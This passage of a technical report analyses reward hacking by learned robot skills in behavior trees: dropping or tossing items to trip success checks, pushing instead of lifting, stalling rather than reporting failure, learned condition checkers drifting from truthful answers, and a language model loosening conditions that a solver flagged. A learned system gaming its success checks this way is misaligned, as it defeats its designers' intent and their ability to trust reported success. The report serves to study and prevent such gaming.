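A success condition depends only on the current state, so even a perfectly accurate one can miss how the skill got there. An item that falls half a meter hits the shelf at about 3.1 m/s (the square root of 2 × 9.81 × 0.5), but once it stops, its position and speed may be the same as if the arm had lowered it. The check can reveal the impact only if it caused damage that the check can detect.

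Rietz and colleagues made their remark about dropping items from an unsafe height to explain one warehouse result. When they limited the actions of skills they had trained without those limits, the robot ran out of time much more often. If Place had learned to drop items, the limits would have blocked the only method it had learned. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure it separately, and they had not trained Place on Item Placed itself. The remark therefore shows what experienced builders of such trees expect from a learned leaf, but it does not document a case.

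A milder documented case comes from robots that don't use behavior trees. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li et al., 2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model first imitated demonstrations, then practiced in simulation with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One task was to move a can to a place beside a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can along the table to the target instead. The same thing happened in a task that required placing one object to the left or right of another. The paper calls this behavior "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut.

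The training algorithm shows why the demonstrations did not prevent this. It belongs to a family called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes a group of attempts at the same task, here eight, and compares them with one another. Each attempt receives the score

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and training makes the actions of attempts with positive scores more likely. If five of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each success then scores about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29 (these figures are worked out here). A successful push and a successful lift both receive +0.77. Pushing therefore gains ground if it succeeds more often than lifting. When all eight attempts succeed, the algorithm discards the group, so nothing can shift the policy back toward lifting. *Prism-GRPO*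 (2026), which describes this reward as "blind within an outcome", ranks attempts with the same outcome by other features of their trajectories. Its purpose is to speed up training, and a ranking of this kind helps against shortcuts only if the features it uses reflect what the designer wants.

The success rate for moving the can rose from 28.1% after imitation to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. The rate rose from 37.5% to 45.3% for placing an object to the left of another, and from 28.7% to 37.5% for placing it to the right. These rates count pushes and lifts together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from pushing.

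### Side effects that no condition mentions

The dropped jar and the pushed can are both objects that the skill is supposed to move. A skill can also change things unrelated to its postcondition, and a designer has much less chance of listing those in advance. Place should achieve only a few things, but the things it should leave alone include every other box on the shelf, the shelf itself, the floor, the forklift and anyone nearby.

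A side effect brings a reward only indirectly, by making the rewarded result easier to reach. If a neighboring box blocks the target, a policy that pushes the box onto the floor succeeds more often than one that has to work around it. More often, the damage has no effect on the reward. A policy with no reason to avoid the neighboring box will sometimes hit it by accident, and training neither directly reinforces these collisions nor removes them.

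Behavior trees offer some protection against side effects, because a side effect of one skill may break a condition that the tree checks for another. In the warehouse, for example, Move sometimes dropped the box on its way to the goal, which broke Have Item. Whether the tree detects a side effect, and whether the skill is penalized for it, depends on which conditions the tree checks and where.

Researchers faced the same difficulty before behavior trees reached robotics. *RL-TOPS* (Ryan and Pendrith, 1998) combined reinforcement learning with teleo-reactive planning, in which a planner chains behaviors by matching what one achieves to what the next requires, and the robot keeps rechecking which of them applies. The system divided a complex task into simple behaviors, learned each by reinforcement learning, and reused the results in other tasks. It could also learn several behaviors at once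 from the same experience. Ryan and Pendrith demonstrated these advantages in a simple simulated environment.

The planner in this system used a much coarser description of the world than the behaviors did, so it could misuse them. A plan could be correct according to the description but fail because of something the description left out. A later extension addressed this with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. It built new features for the planner from the interaction between the robot's detailed actions and the planner's coarse ones. This improved performance, but the learner had trouble with noisy examples that arrived a few at a time.

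For Place, a similar method might learn from past deliveries that placing an item on a crowded shelf tends to make Neighbor On Shelf false. The planner could then choose an emptier shelf, or the designer could add the effect to the declared delete list. This helps only with side effects that leave some trace in the data, so it would not reveal cracked jars if the robot has never had a sensor that responds to cracks.

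### Conditions that hold only for a moment

A skill whose training episode ends at the first success can earn its reward by passing through the success region without staying there. If Place slides a box across the shelf at 1 m/s, the box spends 0.2 seconds in a success region 20 cm wide, so a tree that ticks ten times a second checks the condition about twice while the box is inside. Place receives the full reward at the first of these ticks during training. In the finished tree, Item Placed succeeds briefly and then fails as the box slides on, and the rest of the tree has to continue from wherever the box ends up.

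The height test for the Lego brick has the same weakness even with the right reference point. Suppose the arm flicks the brick upward at 1 m/s. The brick would rise about 5 cm and stay above the 3 cm mark for about 0.13 seconds. The simulation checked every 0.05 seconds, so the brick would count as grasped in at least two checks while in mid-air. This throw would have earned little in the experiment, because Popov and colleagues gave the reward for as long as the state qualified, and a firm grip qualifies for far longer than a throw. But a leaf whose episode ends at the first success would earn the full reward for the throw.

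Rewarding every step can favor a robot that holds an item forever, as the calculation in the previous section showed. Popov and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. In one failed design, the arm held the brick instead of stacking it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. Their final policies avoided such problems and stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

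Rietz and colleagues saw a condition repeatedly become true for only a moment in a small two-dimensional task, where a behavior tree has to move a point to a goal without entering an unsafe region. One learned skill moves the point out of the region if it has strayed inside, and another moves it toward the goal. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the two skills fell into the same kind of loop as Chase cow and Escape from fire. The safety skill made Safe true each time, but the goal skill then drove the point straight back into the region, and it never reached the goal. This was mostly because the goal skill's reward didn't include safety. But the safety skill would still have scored very well on a count of how often it reached its postcondition.

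### What Skalse and colleagues prove

These cases suggest looking for a condition that omits only harmless details. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when that is possible. They compare two rewards, the true one and a proxy that training uses in its place. J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) is its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

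J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π′ to π increases the proxy return but decreases the true return. The jar example fits this definition if the proxy rewards Item Placed and the true reward is given only for an intact jar. Without discounting, always dropping has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 0.45, while always lowering has 0.6 on both.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Over this set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in exactly the same order, or if one gives every policy the same return and so provides no training signal. The result also holds when the set is restricted to policies with near-optimal returns or to nearly deterministic policies.

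The reason is geometric. The return of a policy can be written as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later visits discounted, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Now picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Each reward acts as a slope over this space, with one direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two rewards point in different directions, then from any point with room on all sides there is a small step that goes uphill on one slope and downhill on the other. The policies that give every action at least some probability form a set with that kind of room.

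Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful, unhackable proxy does exist for any true reward when the set of possible policies is finite and the policies don't all behave alike. This proxy ranks policies differently from the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but increasing the proxy reward never makes the house as a whole dirtier. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the reward as long as together they matter less than any one thing it includes. Item Placed fails this test whenever a broken jar on the right spot is worth less than an intact one still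 in the gripper.

For a learned leaf, the theorem implies that if a success condition omits something important, careful wording of the rest can't by itself make it safe. The theorem is much less useful for predicting what will go wrong. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas joint angles and positions vary continuously, and it requires the true reward to depend only on the current state and action. It also counts a pair of rewards as hackable because of just two policies, which training may never come near. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and call their definition arguably too strict. They conclude that, in practice, a designer has to restrict which policies are possible or limit how strongly training optimizes the reward. They also recommend using a learned reward to train a policy under controlled conditions, then validating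 that policy before anyone relies on it.

### When the unexpected solution is better

Li and colleagues describe pushing the can as a more efficient solution than the demonstrated one, not as a failure. They count it in favor of rewarding only the outcome, since a reward for each demonstrated step would have held the robot to grasping. They have a point. People use reinforcement learning partly because they don't know the best way to do a task, and a designer who rejects every unfamiliar method gives up much of the benefit. The demonstrations also don't prove that anyone wanted a grasp, only that grasping worked for the people who produced them.

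But whether pushing is better depends on preferences that the success check leaves out. If the can is closed, the table is clear and only the final position matters, then pushing belongs in Wanted and is not a shortcut in the sense used here. If the can is open and full, a glass stands in its path, or the surface scratches, the same trajectory falls outside Wanted. The reward and the measured success rate are 1 in all of these situations. The real-robot tests covered four other tasks, so there is no evidence of how the pushes would have worked on a real table.

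A designer who can state what the success condition leaves out can calculate whether a skill is reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, the behavior one would otherwise use. If a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition ignores pairs of policies that nobody would use, and it doesn't count a surprising method as hacking if the method is a real improvement.

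In the jar example, suppose the base policy always lowers the jar and delivers 60% of jars intact. The dropping policy delivers 45% intact, so dropping is reward hacking. Now suppose that drops crack only one jar in five. The dropping policy then delivers 72% intact, which is an improvement on the base policy if a cracked jar is no worse than an undelivered one. But it also cracks a jar in 18% of attempts, and the base policy never cracks any. If each cracked jar reduces the return by c times the value of a delivery, the true return of dropping is 0.72 − 0.18c. This falls below 0.6 once c exceeds two thirds, but Item Placed gives no information about c.

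## Writing conditions that are harder to satisfy the wrong way

A designer can close many of these gaps by adding clauses to the success condition, but each clause makes success rarer during training. The versions of Item Placed below illustrate this, using thresholds and calculations worked out for this report rather than taken from an experiment.

### Item Placed in six clauses

The original check accepts any state where the item's center is within 10 cm of the target. Each row of the table adds one clause to those above it.

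| Clause | What it rules out | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The item is within 10 cm of the target | Leaving the item somewhere else | Sliding the item past the target |
| Its speed is below 2 cm/s | Sliding it past | Holding it there without letting go |
| The suction is off and the arm is at least 5 cm away | Holding it or propping it up | Dropping it |
| It landed at 0.5 m/s or less | Dropping it from more than about 1.3 cm | Shoving a neighboring box off the shelf |
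| No other item has moved by more than 1 cm | Shoving the neighbor | Leaving the item where it soon tips over |
| All of this holds for ten ticks in a row | Tipping over within a second | Squeezing a jar until it cracks |

The speed limit can't be much lower than 2 cm/s. If the position reading jitters by 1 mm between ticks and the tree ticks ten times a second, the calculated speed is off by 1 cm/s, so a stricter limit would often reject a box at rest. Measuring the landing speed requires a checker that runs faster than the tree. A 5 cm drop takes 0.1 seconds and ends at about 1 m/s, so a checker that ran only at ticks could detect the item in the gripper at one tick and lying still at the next.

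The last three clauses depend on earlier events, so the checker has to record the landing speed, the starting positions of the other items, and the number of ticks for which the other clauses have held. These records become part of the state x, and the policy needs them as inputs. Otherwise, the policy can receive identical inputs in two situations that earn different rewards.

The clause about other items is the hardest to get right. It covers only items that the robot can track, and it can fail because of events the robot didn't cause, such as the forklift bumping the shelf. On a crowded shelf, it may also make success impossible, even when the designer would have let the robot slide a neighboring item over by 2 cm.

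Success checks in published work can be much shorter than this. In the PickAndPlace task that Potteiger and colleagues use, a simulated gripper moves a block to a target on or above the table. The task is complete once the block is within 5 cm of the target, even if the block is still moving. A release clause wouldn't work in this task, because the gripper has to hold the block at any target above the table.

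Schmeil and colleagues use a release clause in MiniGrid, a family of simulated grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. Their condition for clearing an obstacle from a door requires that the agent sees the door, that the obstacle no longer blocks it, and, as the release clause, that the agent is not holding the obstacle. The conditions use only what the agent can see, so without the requirement to see the door, an agent might pass the check by turning away from it.

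### When Place lets go

The release clause conflicts with the warehouse tree, which runs Place only while Have Item is true. This caused no trouble under the original check, because Item Placed became true while the gripper still held the item. Under the stricter check, Have Item fails as soon as Place lets go, but Item Placed can't succeed until the arm has moved away and ten ticks have passed. In between, the ticks reach Near Item, which succeeds, and Grasp picks the item up again. The robot could repeat this cycle forever.

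One solution is a hand-written skill that takes over after the release:

```
Fallback
    Item Placed?
    Sequence:  Just Released At Target?  Withdraw Arm
    Sequence:  Have Item?  At Goal?  Place
    ...
```

Withdraw Arm moves the arm back and returns running while the item settles. Training has to follow the same order, so the training code should run Withdraw Arm to the end and then score Place as a success or failure. If an episode ended whenever the state left Place's operating region, every episode would end at the release, before any reward.

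Just Released At Target also needs a time limit. Without one, the robot would wait forever if the item landed too hard, because Item Placed would never succeed. After the limit, Grasp picks the item up and Place tries again. This creates a loophole if the checker starts new records with each attempt. A jar that cracked in the first drop passes if Place sets it down gently the second time. A neighboring item that fell in the first attempt is already on the floor when the second begins, so it counts as unmoved.

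### Learning from a rarer success

In an invented example, an untrained policy gets the item within 10 cm of the target in one episode out of 1,000. The other five clauses hold in 50%, 25%, 20%, 90% and 90% of the episodes that pass all the clauses before them. The full condition then holds in about one episode out of 49,000. The holding time also delays the reward.

Potential-based shaping can guide the policy toward such a rare success without changing which policy is best. Another option is to add the clauses gradually. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner credit their curriculum's results on tasks with hazards to teaching the policy to reach the goal before the safety requirement applies, so that the two do not conflict from the beginning. For Place, however, a first stage that rewards position alone would teach the policy to drop the item, and later stages would have to undo this. It may be better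 to apply all six clauses from the start and begin early episodes with the item just above the shelf, where a gentle placement is easy to find and any drop would be short.

### Conditions on the whole trajectory

Clauses about landing speed or moved neighbors describe a trajectory, and temporal behavior trees provide a standard way to write them. Their leaves contain formulas built from a few operators, which *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (2025) explains in plain terms. "Eventually" requires something to become true within a given range of steps, "always" requires it to be true throughout the range, and "until" requires one thing to stay true until another becomes true. With these, a delivery of at most 200 ticks could have the condition

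```
always[0,199]      landing speed at most 0.5 m/s, other items within 1 cm
and
eventually[0,190]  always[0,9]  within 10 cm, below 2 cm/s, released
```

The first half covers the entire delivery, including failed attempts, so a gentle second placement no longer makes up for a hard first one. The second half is a reach-and-hold formula. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (Matheu, Baras and Belta, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity has to reach 5 within 11 steps and then stay at or above 5 for three steps.

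This works only if nothing resets the "always" clause. Schmeil and colleagues deliberately reset a leaf that has failed for good, so that the agent can try again. In their example, a condition is true, true, false, true and true over five steps. The run violates "always" but still reaches the state that counts as success. They prove that a run succeeds exactly when it satisfies the specification for trees whose leaves can never fail for good, such as those that contain only "eventually". In their experiments, the penalty for a failed leaf was 1% of the reward for completing it. Ignoring discounting, a policy could fail a leaf 50 times and still keep half of that reward. A designer who needs the clause to hold without exception can end the episode without a reward when the clause is violated.

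Temporal conditions can also rule out unwanted methods. A sequence holds if the run can be split so that the first part satisfies the first child and the second part satisfies the second. The robot that pushed a can to its target instead of carrying it would fail the sequence "eventually lifted by 3 cm, then eventually at the target". But a robot could still satisfy this sequence by lifting the can briefly, putting it down and pushing it the rest of the way. The condition "lifted until above the target" would prevent this.

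*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) gives the matching robustness score for a sequence:

score = the maximum over cut points u of min(score of the first child up to u, score of the second child after u).

If the robot lifts the can by 5 cm and leaves it 4 cm from the target, with 10 cm allowed, the margins are 2 and 6 and the score is 2. Taking the smallest margin causes trouble when clauses have different units. Suppose Item Placed measures distance in centimeters and speed in meters per second. An item 25 cm from the target then scores −15 whether it lies still or moves at 1 m/s, so slowing it down doesn't raise the score. Once all the clauses hold, the score can't exceed 0.02, the largest possible speed margin, and moving the item closer to the target doesn't raise it. The designer has to rescale the margins before combining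 them.

The original temporal behavior trees had an operator for up to n repetitions of a behavior. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner replaced it with one for an exact number of repetitions, because "up to n" is trivial to satisfy. The original operator suits a program that monitors a robot, but a policy trained on it could succeed by doing nothing.

Even a method that guarantees satisfaction leaves this problem in place. Matheu and colleagues do not train a policy. They take a linear model of the robot and a temporal behavior tree, and an optimization program finds the actions that satisfy the tree with the least control effort. In one case study, a robot visits location A and then location B. If its battery starts below 80%, it has to visit the charger in between. The formula for the charger requires only that the robot be there at some step, and the battery variable records only the initial charge.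 A robot that drives through the charging area without stopping therefore satisfies the specification, and minimizing effort favors short detours. (This follows from the formula. The case study was a demonstration of the method and did not model charging.)

The method is also slow. Finding the solution took 97 seconds for one robot and 25 time steps, and 308 seconds for three robots and 20 time steps. The number of constraints for a sequence of k parts grows roughly as the number of time steps to the power k + 1, so doubling the time steps for a three-part sequence multiplies the constraints by about 16.

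Matheu and colleagues use a third truth value, Unknown, that would also help with ordinary conditions. It covers runs that are not yet decided and measurements too close to a threshold. With an uncertainty of 1 cm, Item Placed would be true up to 9 cm from the target, false from 11 cm and Unknown in between. They use such a margin to encourage the robot to drive well into a goal area. A condition leaf in a standard tree can't return Unknown, but a designer can count Unknown as failure, so a policy that stops right at the edge gets no reward.

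### A language model writes the conditions and a solver checks them

Potteiger and colleagues write conditions automatically with a masking reward behavior tree. The tree calculates rewards for a single policy and limits which actions the policy can take, but it does not switch between skills. Each subtask needs two conditions: a completion condition, such as "the agent has the key", and a proximity condition, such as "the agent is next to the key". The policy receives a reward when either condition becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again. Each subtask also has two action masks, one allowing only the actions needed to approach the object and the other only those needed to handle it.

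ChatGPT-5 divides the task into subtasks and writes the conditions and masks. Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints or proves that none exist, then checks the conditions against a model of the environment. It considers runs of 25 steps and tests five specifications:

| Specification | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Completion is correct | In every run that ends with the task complete, the subtask's completion condition was true at some step |
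| Completion is not trivial | There are several runs in which the completion condition is never true |
| Proximity is correct | Whenever the completion condition becomes true, the proximity condition was true one step earlier |
| Proximity is not trivial | There are several runs in which the proximity condition is never true |
| Conditions persist | There are several runs that complete the task in which every completion condition, once true, stays true |

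If a check fails, the language model receives the faulty condition, a description of the failure and any counterexample, and tries again. A check that runs for more than 15 minutes without finding a counterexample counts as passed, though no check took more than 8 minutes.

The door condition in the LockedRoom task failed the persistence check. The agent has to open the door of the room that contains the key, and the language model's first condition was that the door's state is "open". But the simulation assigns the value −1 to any object that is missing or hidden, and an agent standing in the doorway hides the door. Walking through the door therefore made the condition false, so no run could complete the task with the condition intact. The language model changed it to "open or −1".

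In MiniGrid this repair looks harmless, because an agent can stand in a doorway only if the door is open. But "open or not visible" would be a poor condition for a robot with a camera, because the robot could satisfy it by looking away. Schmeil and colleagues' rule that the agent must see the door avoids this problem, though it would fail the persistence check here.

The other reported repair was for a task in which a block had two possible targets. Z3 found a run in which the block reached the target before the gripper was close enough to satisfy the proximity condition. The language model increased the permitted distance, so this repair, like the first, loosened a condition.

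### What the solver establishes

A completion condition that passes the completion check is necessary for the task, but it may not be sufficient evidence that the skill completed the intended subtask. Suppose the condition for delivering an item is "within 1 m of the target" and the finished task requires 10 cm. The condition passes the completion check because every run that ends within 10 cm has also been within 1 m. It also passes the check for triviality because in many runs the item never comes within 1 m.

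A stricter condition can fail the procedure's checks where a looser one passes. If the condition for moving the block to its target also required the gripper to let go, Z3 could produce a run that completes PickAndPlace with the block still in the gripper, and the language model would have to drop the requirement. Requiring a release in the finished task would also cause a failure in the persistence check, because "holding the block" could not stay true to the end of any successful run. The language model would then have to weaken that condition, perhaps to "holding the block or block at the target". Potteiger and colleagues do not report these examples, which follow from the specifications. The examples suggest that the procedure is good at finding conditions that would block learning but poor at catching conditions that a policy could game.

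Z3 could check the other direction if somebody supplied a formula for the bad outcome. For the warehouse, it could search for a run in which Item Placed is true while the item is still in the gripper, and return any such run as a counterexample. But whoever writes the formula has to think of the gripper, and a language model that left it out of the condition may leave it out of the formula too.

The proofs also depend on how closely the model matches the simulation. The MiniGrid model matches it, but the model of the gripper tasks is simplified. The proofs cover only 25 steps, while training episodes lasted up to 500, so they do not cover failures that take longer to develop.

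Where no model is available, Potteiger and colleagues suggest testing the conditions on expert demonstrations, but they point out that this test can reject a condition because of the expert's habits. For example, if the expert always drops the key after unlocking the door, every demonstration violates the persistence of "has the key", even though an agent could keep it.

They trained policies on five groups of tasks:

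| Task | What the agent has to do | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Pick up a key, open a locked door, reach a goal | Agent at the goal |
| LockedRoom | Get a key from one of six rooms, open a locked door, reach a goal | Agent at the goal |
| DroneSupplier | Get a key from one of six boxes, open one of six doors | Correct door open |
| PickAndPlace | Move a block to a target | Block within 5 cm |
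| PickAndPlace2 | Move a block to the correct one of two targets | Block within 5 cm of that target |

Each task had a predictable version and one with a 5% chance of an accident, such as dropping the key. Rewarding only the finished task led to almost no success. Rewarding each subtask once also failed in PickAndPlace2, the two-target task. In LockedRoom, the success rate was at least 80% with the action masks and at most 70% without them.

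The results were less consistent when Potteiger and colleagues transferred the DroneSupplier policies to a realistic drone simulator and ran 100 episodes of each.

| Reward used in training | Success, predictable version | Success, version with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Finished task only | 0% | 0% |
| Each subtask once | 5% | 57% |
| Repeated rewards and penalties | 94% | 45% |
| Repeated rewards and penalties, with masks | 97% | 94% |

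With accidents and no masks, the reward given once per subtask did better than the repeated one. All these rates use the final checks in the previous table, so they don't show whether any policy gamed a subtask condition along the way.

### Conditions learned from images

Nobody can write a formula for some conditions, such as whether a jar in a camera image is upright. A large vision-language model can check them, but it is too slow and expensive to run at every tick. A smaller network can learn to do so, though what its answers mean depends partly on how it is trained. Moon and Cohen's *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees* uses a method called CERL (condition-node expert-regularized reinforcement learning). Its trees contain questions such as "Is the target object directly in front of the agent?", and the answers determine one simple action per step, such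 as moving forward. The actions are fixed, so only the conditions are learned.

A network trained purely to complete the task has no reason to answer the questions truthfully. If answering "yes" to "Is turning left required to reach the object?" leads to a useful action, the reward favors "yes" whatever the image shows. Moon and Cohen call this semantic drift. To limit it, they first train the network to copy answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a vision-language model. They then train it by reinforcement learning to minimize

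the reinforcement learning loss + λ × the error on the stored answers,

where λ sets how strongly the stored answers hold the conditions in place. Each training run used 1,000 or 10,000 of these answers, depending on the task, and all of them together cost about $97.

The table gives averages over seven tasks involving card games and grid worlds. Agreement is the share of answers that match those of GPT-4.1-mini.

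| Training | Tasks completed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers only | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Reward only | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Stored answers, then reward | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Stored answers, then both with λ = 0.1 | 79.9% | 89.5% |
| Stored answers, then both with λ = 1 | 78.0% | 91.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini itself completed 84.9% of tasks, but took about 63 seconds per episode compared with 0.09 seconds for the small networks.

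The averages partly hide the drift, because training on reward alone failed completely on some tasks. The drift is easier to see where that training worked. On a small grid with holes in the ice, the network trained only on reward reached the goal in 97.8% of episodes, but its answers agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's only 73.1% of the time. The network trained only on stored answers agreed 91.5% of the time and reached the goal in 65.5% of episodes. Someone who looked only at the success rate would choose the first network and get a tree whose conditions often don't match their labels, so it would be a mistake to reuse one of those conditions to reward a learned leaf.

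High agreement doesn't make a condition correct either. In an arithmetic card game, GPT-4.1-mini completed only 78% of episodes, while the best small network completed 89%, so copying GPT-4.1-mini more closely doesn't always improve results.

For a condition like Item Placed, it is safer to train the checker on labels alone and keep it fixed while Place learns. Place may still learn to produce images that the checker misjudges, as the robot did when it held its gripper in front of the camera. Labels collected before training are unlikely to include such images, so there is reason to label some of the situations that the learned skill reaches. Moon and Cohen tried a version of this, in which the network being trained increasingly chose the actions while GPT-4.1-mini labeled the results. With the same number of labels and the same λ of 0.1, the final networks agreed with GPT-4.1-mini slightly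 more often (90.2% compared with 89.5%) but completed fewer tasks (74.0% compared with 79.9%). Moon and Cohen suggest that the limited number of labels caused this, since the half-trained network produced few successful episodes to learn from.

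## How the shape of the tree decides which shortcuts pay

The nodes around a skill also affect which shortcuts are worth taking. They determine what happens after the skill succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and the reward often depends on those later events. For the same skill and condition, the best policy may place an item carefully in one tree and throw it in another.

This section is mostly analysis. The node rules come from the literature on behavior trees, but the step counts, success rates and rewards are invented examples unless the text names a source. The calculations are not from the papers, and they omit discounting except where γ appears.

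### Throwing the item at the shelf

Suppose Place has two methods. A careful placement takes 40 steps, and the item stays on the target in 95% of attempts and never reaches it in the rest. A toss takes 8 steps, and the item touches the target in 90% of attempts but stays there in only 20%. Item Placed tests only the item's position, so a brief touch makes it true. The reward is 1 for success, minus 0.01 per step.

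Careful placement earns 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 whether the episode ends at first contact or the item has to stay. The toss earns 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 if the episode ends at first contact, but only 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12 if the item has to stay.

A designer can write a holding time into the condition, but the tree can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot has to drive back to its base after each delivery:

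```
Sequence
    Deliver Item      (a subtree that starts by checking Item Placed)
    Return To Base
```

If this sequence has memory, it does not tick Deliver Item again once that subtree has succeeded. A toss only has to touch the target once, and the robot then drives off even if the item doesn't stay there. Only two in nine tosses that touch the target stay there, but the sequence returns success for all nine. Colledanchise and Ögren show that nodes without memory can reproduce any node with memory if extra conditions are added. Here the extra condition would be "Item Placed has been true", which is easier to satisfy than "Item Placed is true".

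Without memory, the sequence checks Item Placed at every tick of the drive back. When the item bounces away, the robot returns, picks it up and tosses it again until it stays, which takes five tosses on average. If each toss is a separate training episode that ends at first contact, Place receives a reward of 0.82 per toss. The repeated tosses bring its total to 4.1 per finished delivery, compared with 0.58 for careful placement.

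Even a reward that comes only when the item stays can favor the toss if the robot may try as often as it likes:

| Reward and costs | Careful placement | Toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at first contact | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 1 if the item stays, one attempt | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 1 if the item stays, unlimited attempts, free pickups | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1 if the item stays, unlimited attempts, 30 steps per pickup | 0.56 | −0.60 |

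Five tosses take 40 steps, while careful placement takes 42 on average because it sometimes needs a second attempt. Tossing therefore scores slightly better as long as Grasp's pickup time doesn't count against Place. Counting even one step per pickup reverses the result. Giving the reward once, for a condition that still holds at the end of the whole task, and penalizing every step until then, whichever skill is running, removes the incentive to toss.

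*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this comparison. Its once-per-subtask reward, which failed on the task with two targets, resembles a node with memory because it does not change when a completed subtask is undone. Potteiger and colleagues also ran every task without accidents to see whether rechecking helps when the agent itself undoes a step. Their results support rechecking in training, but they did not test a policy that can briefly satisfy a condition by a careless method.

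### Repairs by another skill

When Place tosses the item and misses, Grasp has to pick it up again and receives the penalty for the extra steps. The same problem can arise when a skill chooses a route. Suppose Move can carry the item to the goal by a direct route of 20 steps or a detour of 60. A bump on the direct route shakes the item out of the gripper, and other skills need 200 steps to recover it before Move can finish. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1.

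| | Detour | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps by Move | 60 | 20 |
| Steps by other skills | 0 | 200 |
| Cost if only Move's steps count | 6 | 2 |
| Cost if all steps count | 6 | 22 |

The reward for reaching the goal is the same on both routes, so training that counts only Move's own steps selects the direct one. Each delivery then takes 220 steps instead of 60. The direct route would be better if the repair took fewer than 40 steps, or if the bump dislodged the item on fewer than one trip in five.

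Kartašev and colleagues measured how much repair times can matter in Minecraft. In one scenario, the agent had to defeat a hostile near a fire, and stepping back out of the fire took little time. Agents trained without the ACCs averaged 446 steps, and agents trained with them averaged 422 to 460. In the other scenario, the agent had to reach a cow without attracting a hostile. Agents averaged 952 steps without the ACCs and 176 with the most effective ACC setting. Kartašev and colleagues attribute the difference to the long fight that follows when the agent gets too close to the hostile. The ordinary reward left the hostile out, so these figures show how much time repairs take rather than an incentive to cause them.

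Reinforcement learning has a standard way to charge a skill for the time it spends without control. Pereira and Engel treat their learned nodes as options, a term for actions that can last several steps. Suppose Move takes action a in state x, loses control, and regains it τ steps later in state x′. The learning target for q(x, a) is then

R + γ^τ × max q(x′, a′),

where R is the discounted sum of all rewards and charges during the τ steps, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in x′. If τ includes the 200 steps of repair, the direct route carries its full cost. If the clock stops when Move loses control, τ is 1 and the repair drops out of the calculation.

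Training also leaves out the repair if the episode ends when an ACC breaks and the next one starts after the repair, as in two of the settings of Kartašev and colleagues. The penalty for breaking the condition then has to account for the repair. In the example with the bump, the matching penalty would be 20. A single penalty for every ACC can't match both a short repair, such as stepping out of a fire, and a long one, such as a fight.

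Counting all steps also has drawbacks. Move's return then includes delays it didn't cause, such as waiting for the forklift. These delays don't favor either route if they are equally likely on both, but they make the returns noisier and learning slower. Counting all steps also makes the best route depend on the other skills. If a better Grasp cuts the repair to 30 steps, the direct route takes 50 steps in total and becomes the better one, so Move would need retraining.

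### Fallbacks

A fallback runs its second child only if the first one fails, so failing can earn the first child more reward. Suppose the first child is Place and the second calls a human worker, who needs 100 steps and succeeds 98% of the time. Place has an action that reports failure, which it can take on its first step. The table compares reporting failure immediately with trying a careful placement and calling the worker only if it fails.

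| What the reward counts | Try first | Fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback's success, minus Place's own steps | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| The fallback's success, minus all steps | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Place's own success, minus its own steps | 0.55 | −0.01 |

Each rule in the last two rows removes the incentive to fail early, but the two lead to different policies when the alternative is quick. If the worker needed only 10 steps, counting all steps would favor failing at once (0.87 compared with 0.59), while rewarding only Place's own success would still favor trying. Counting all steps is therefore better if the designer wants the quickest delivery, and rewarding only Place's own success is better if the worker should be a last resort.

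A skill without an action for reporting failure can still pass its work to another skill by breaking one of its own preconditions. In the warehouse tree, Place can do this by dropping the item, which gives control to Grasp. The rule about whose steps count also applies here.

Penalizing a skill for reporting failure creates the opposite problem. A fallback doesn't move on to its next child while the current one returns running, so if Place jams and never reports failure, the worker is never called. Suppose the penalty is 1 for failure and 0.01 for each step, with 60 steps left in the episode. If running out of time has no penalty of its own, stalling until the end brings a total penalty of 0.60, which is less than the penalty of 1 for reporting the failure.

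Without discounting, an equal penalty for running out of time solves this. With discounting, the policy can still gain by postponing the penalty. If failure costs f and each step costs c, stalling for T steps costs

c × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) + γᵀ × f,

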